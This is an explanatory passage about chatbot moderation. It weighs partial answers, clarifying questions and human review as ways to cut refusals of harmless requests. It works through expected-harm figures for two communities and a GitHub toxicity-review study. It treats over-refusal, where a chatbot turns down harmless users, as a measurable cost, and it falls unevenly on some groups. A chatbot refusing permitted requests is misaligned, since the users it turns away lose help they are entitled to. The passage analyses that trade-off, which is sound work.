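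A chatbot can give part of an answer, such as general information without dangerous detail. Suppose a partial answer harms a harmless user 40% as much as a refusal would, and giving one to a malicious user does 10% as much harm as a full answer would. At c = 20, the expected harm from a partial answer is 0.4 × (1 − p) + 2p, where p is the probability that the request is harmful. A partial answer is the best choice when p is between about 2.2% and 23%.

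Without partial answers, the operator would refuse everything above 4.8%. Partial answers help harmless users whose requests score between 4.8% and 23%, but those who score between 2.2% and 4.8% get a partial answer instead of a full one. Partial answers don't change how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a group whose harmless requests tend to score higher still gets full answers less often. Some requests, such as for an insult, may also have no part that is safe to answer.

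A clarifying question can make harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart, because the reply adds information. It works best when an honest reply changes what the chatbot should write. For example, a user who says a quoted message came from a friend may need the chatbot to explain it. That explanation would do little harm even if the user were lying. A question about identity works less well, because an attacker can lie.

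Human review can also improve separability if reviewers understand the community's language. The operator could send people every message that the strict threshold would block and the lenient one would allow. For B, that would be 260 harmless messages and 35 attacks a day. If the reviewers made no mistakes, B's cost at c = 20 would fall to 340. If they misjudged more than about 27% of each kind, B would do better with the strict threshold and no review. Fluency doesn't guarantee good judgement, since reviewers fluent in Arabic twice wrongly removed the Instagram post that reclaimed Arabic slurs.

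The burden of each review must also be small. With perfect reviewers, B's 295 reviews a day bring a gain worth 260 false refusals, so each review must count for less than about 0.9 false refusals. In Besanson's illustration, a referral counts as much as five wrongful blocks, and at that weight the burden of review would far outweigh the gain.

An operator can save money by sending human reviewers only the cases where a mistake is likely. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a validator to select doubtful verdicts about conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers estimated that only 0.105% of the verdicts the validator didn't select were wrong.

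But toxic conversations were so rare that the missed harm rate could be much higher than this low figure. The checks found 4 toxic conversations among 4,800 that the model had called harmless, and 7 harmless ones among 200 that it had called toxic. For these two error rates to average 0.105%, the model must have called only about 0.6% of the unselected conversations toxic. It would then have missed roughly 12% of the toxic conversations that no person reviewed, though an estimate based on four cases is very uncertain.

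None of these alternatives spreads the burden evenly by itself. In the review scheme for A and B, people would check 26% of B's harmless messages and 9% of A's, so B's members would wait more often and have more of their messages read by strangers. They would also get more partial answers and extra questions, for the same reason. A short delay or an extra question is usually better than a refusal. But reviewing B's messages well requires people who know B's language, and many of them would be members of B who would have to read abuse aimed at their own community.
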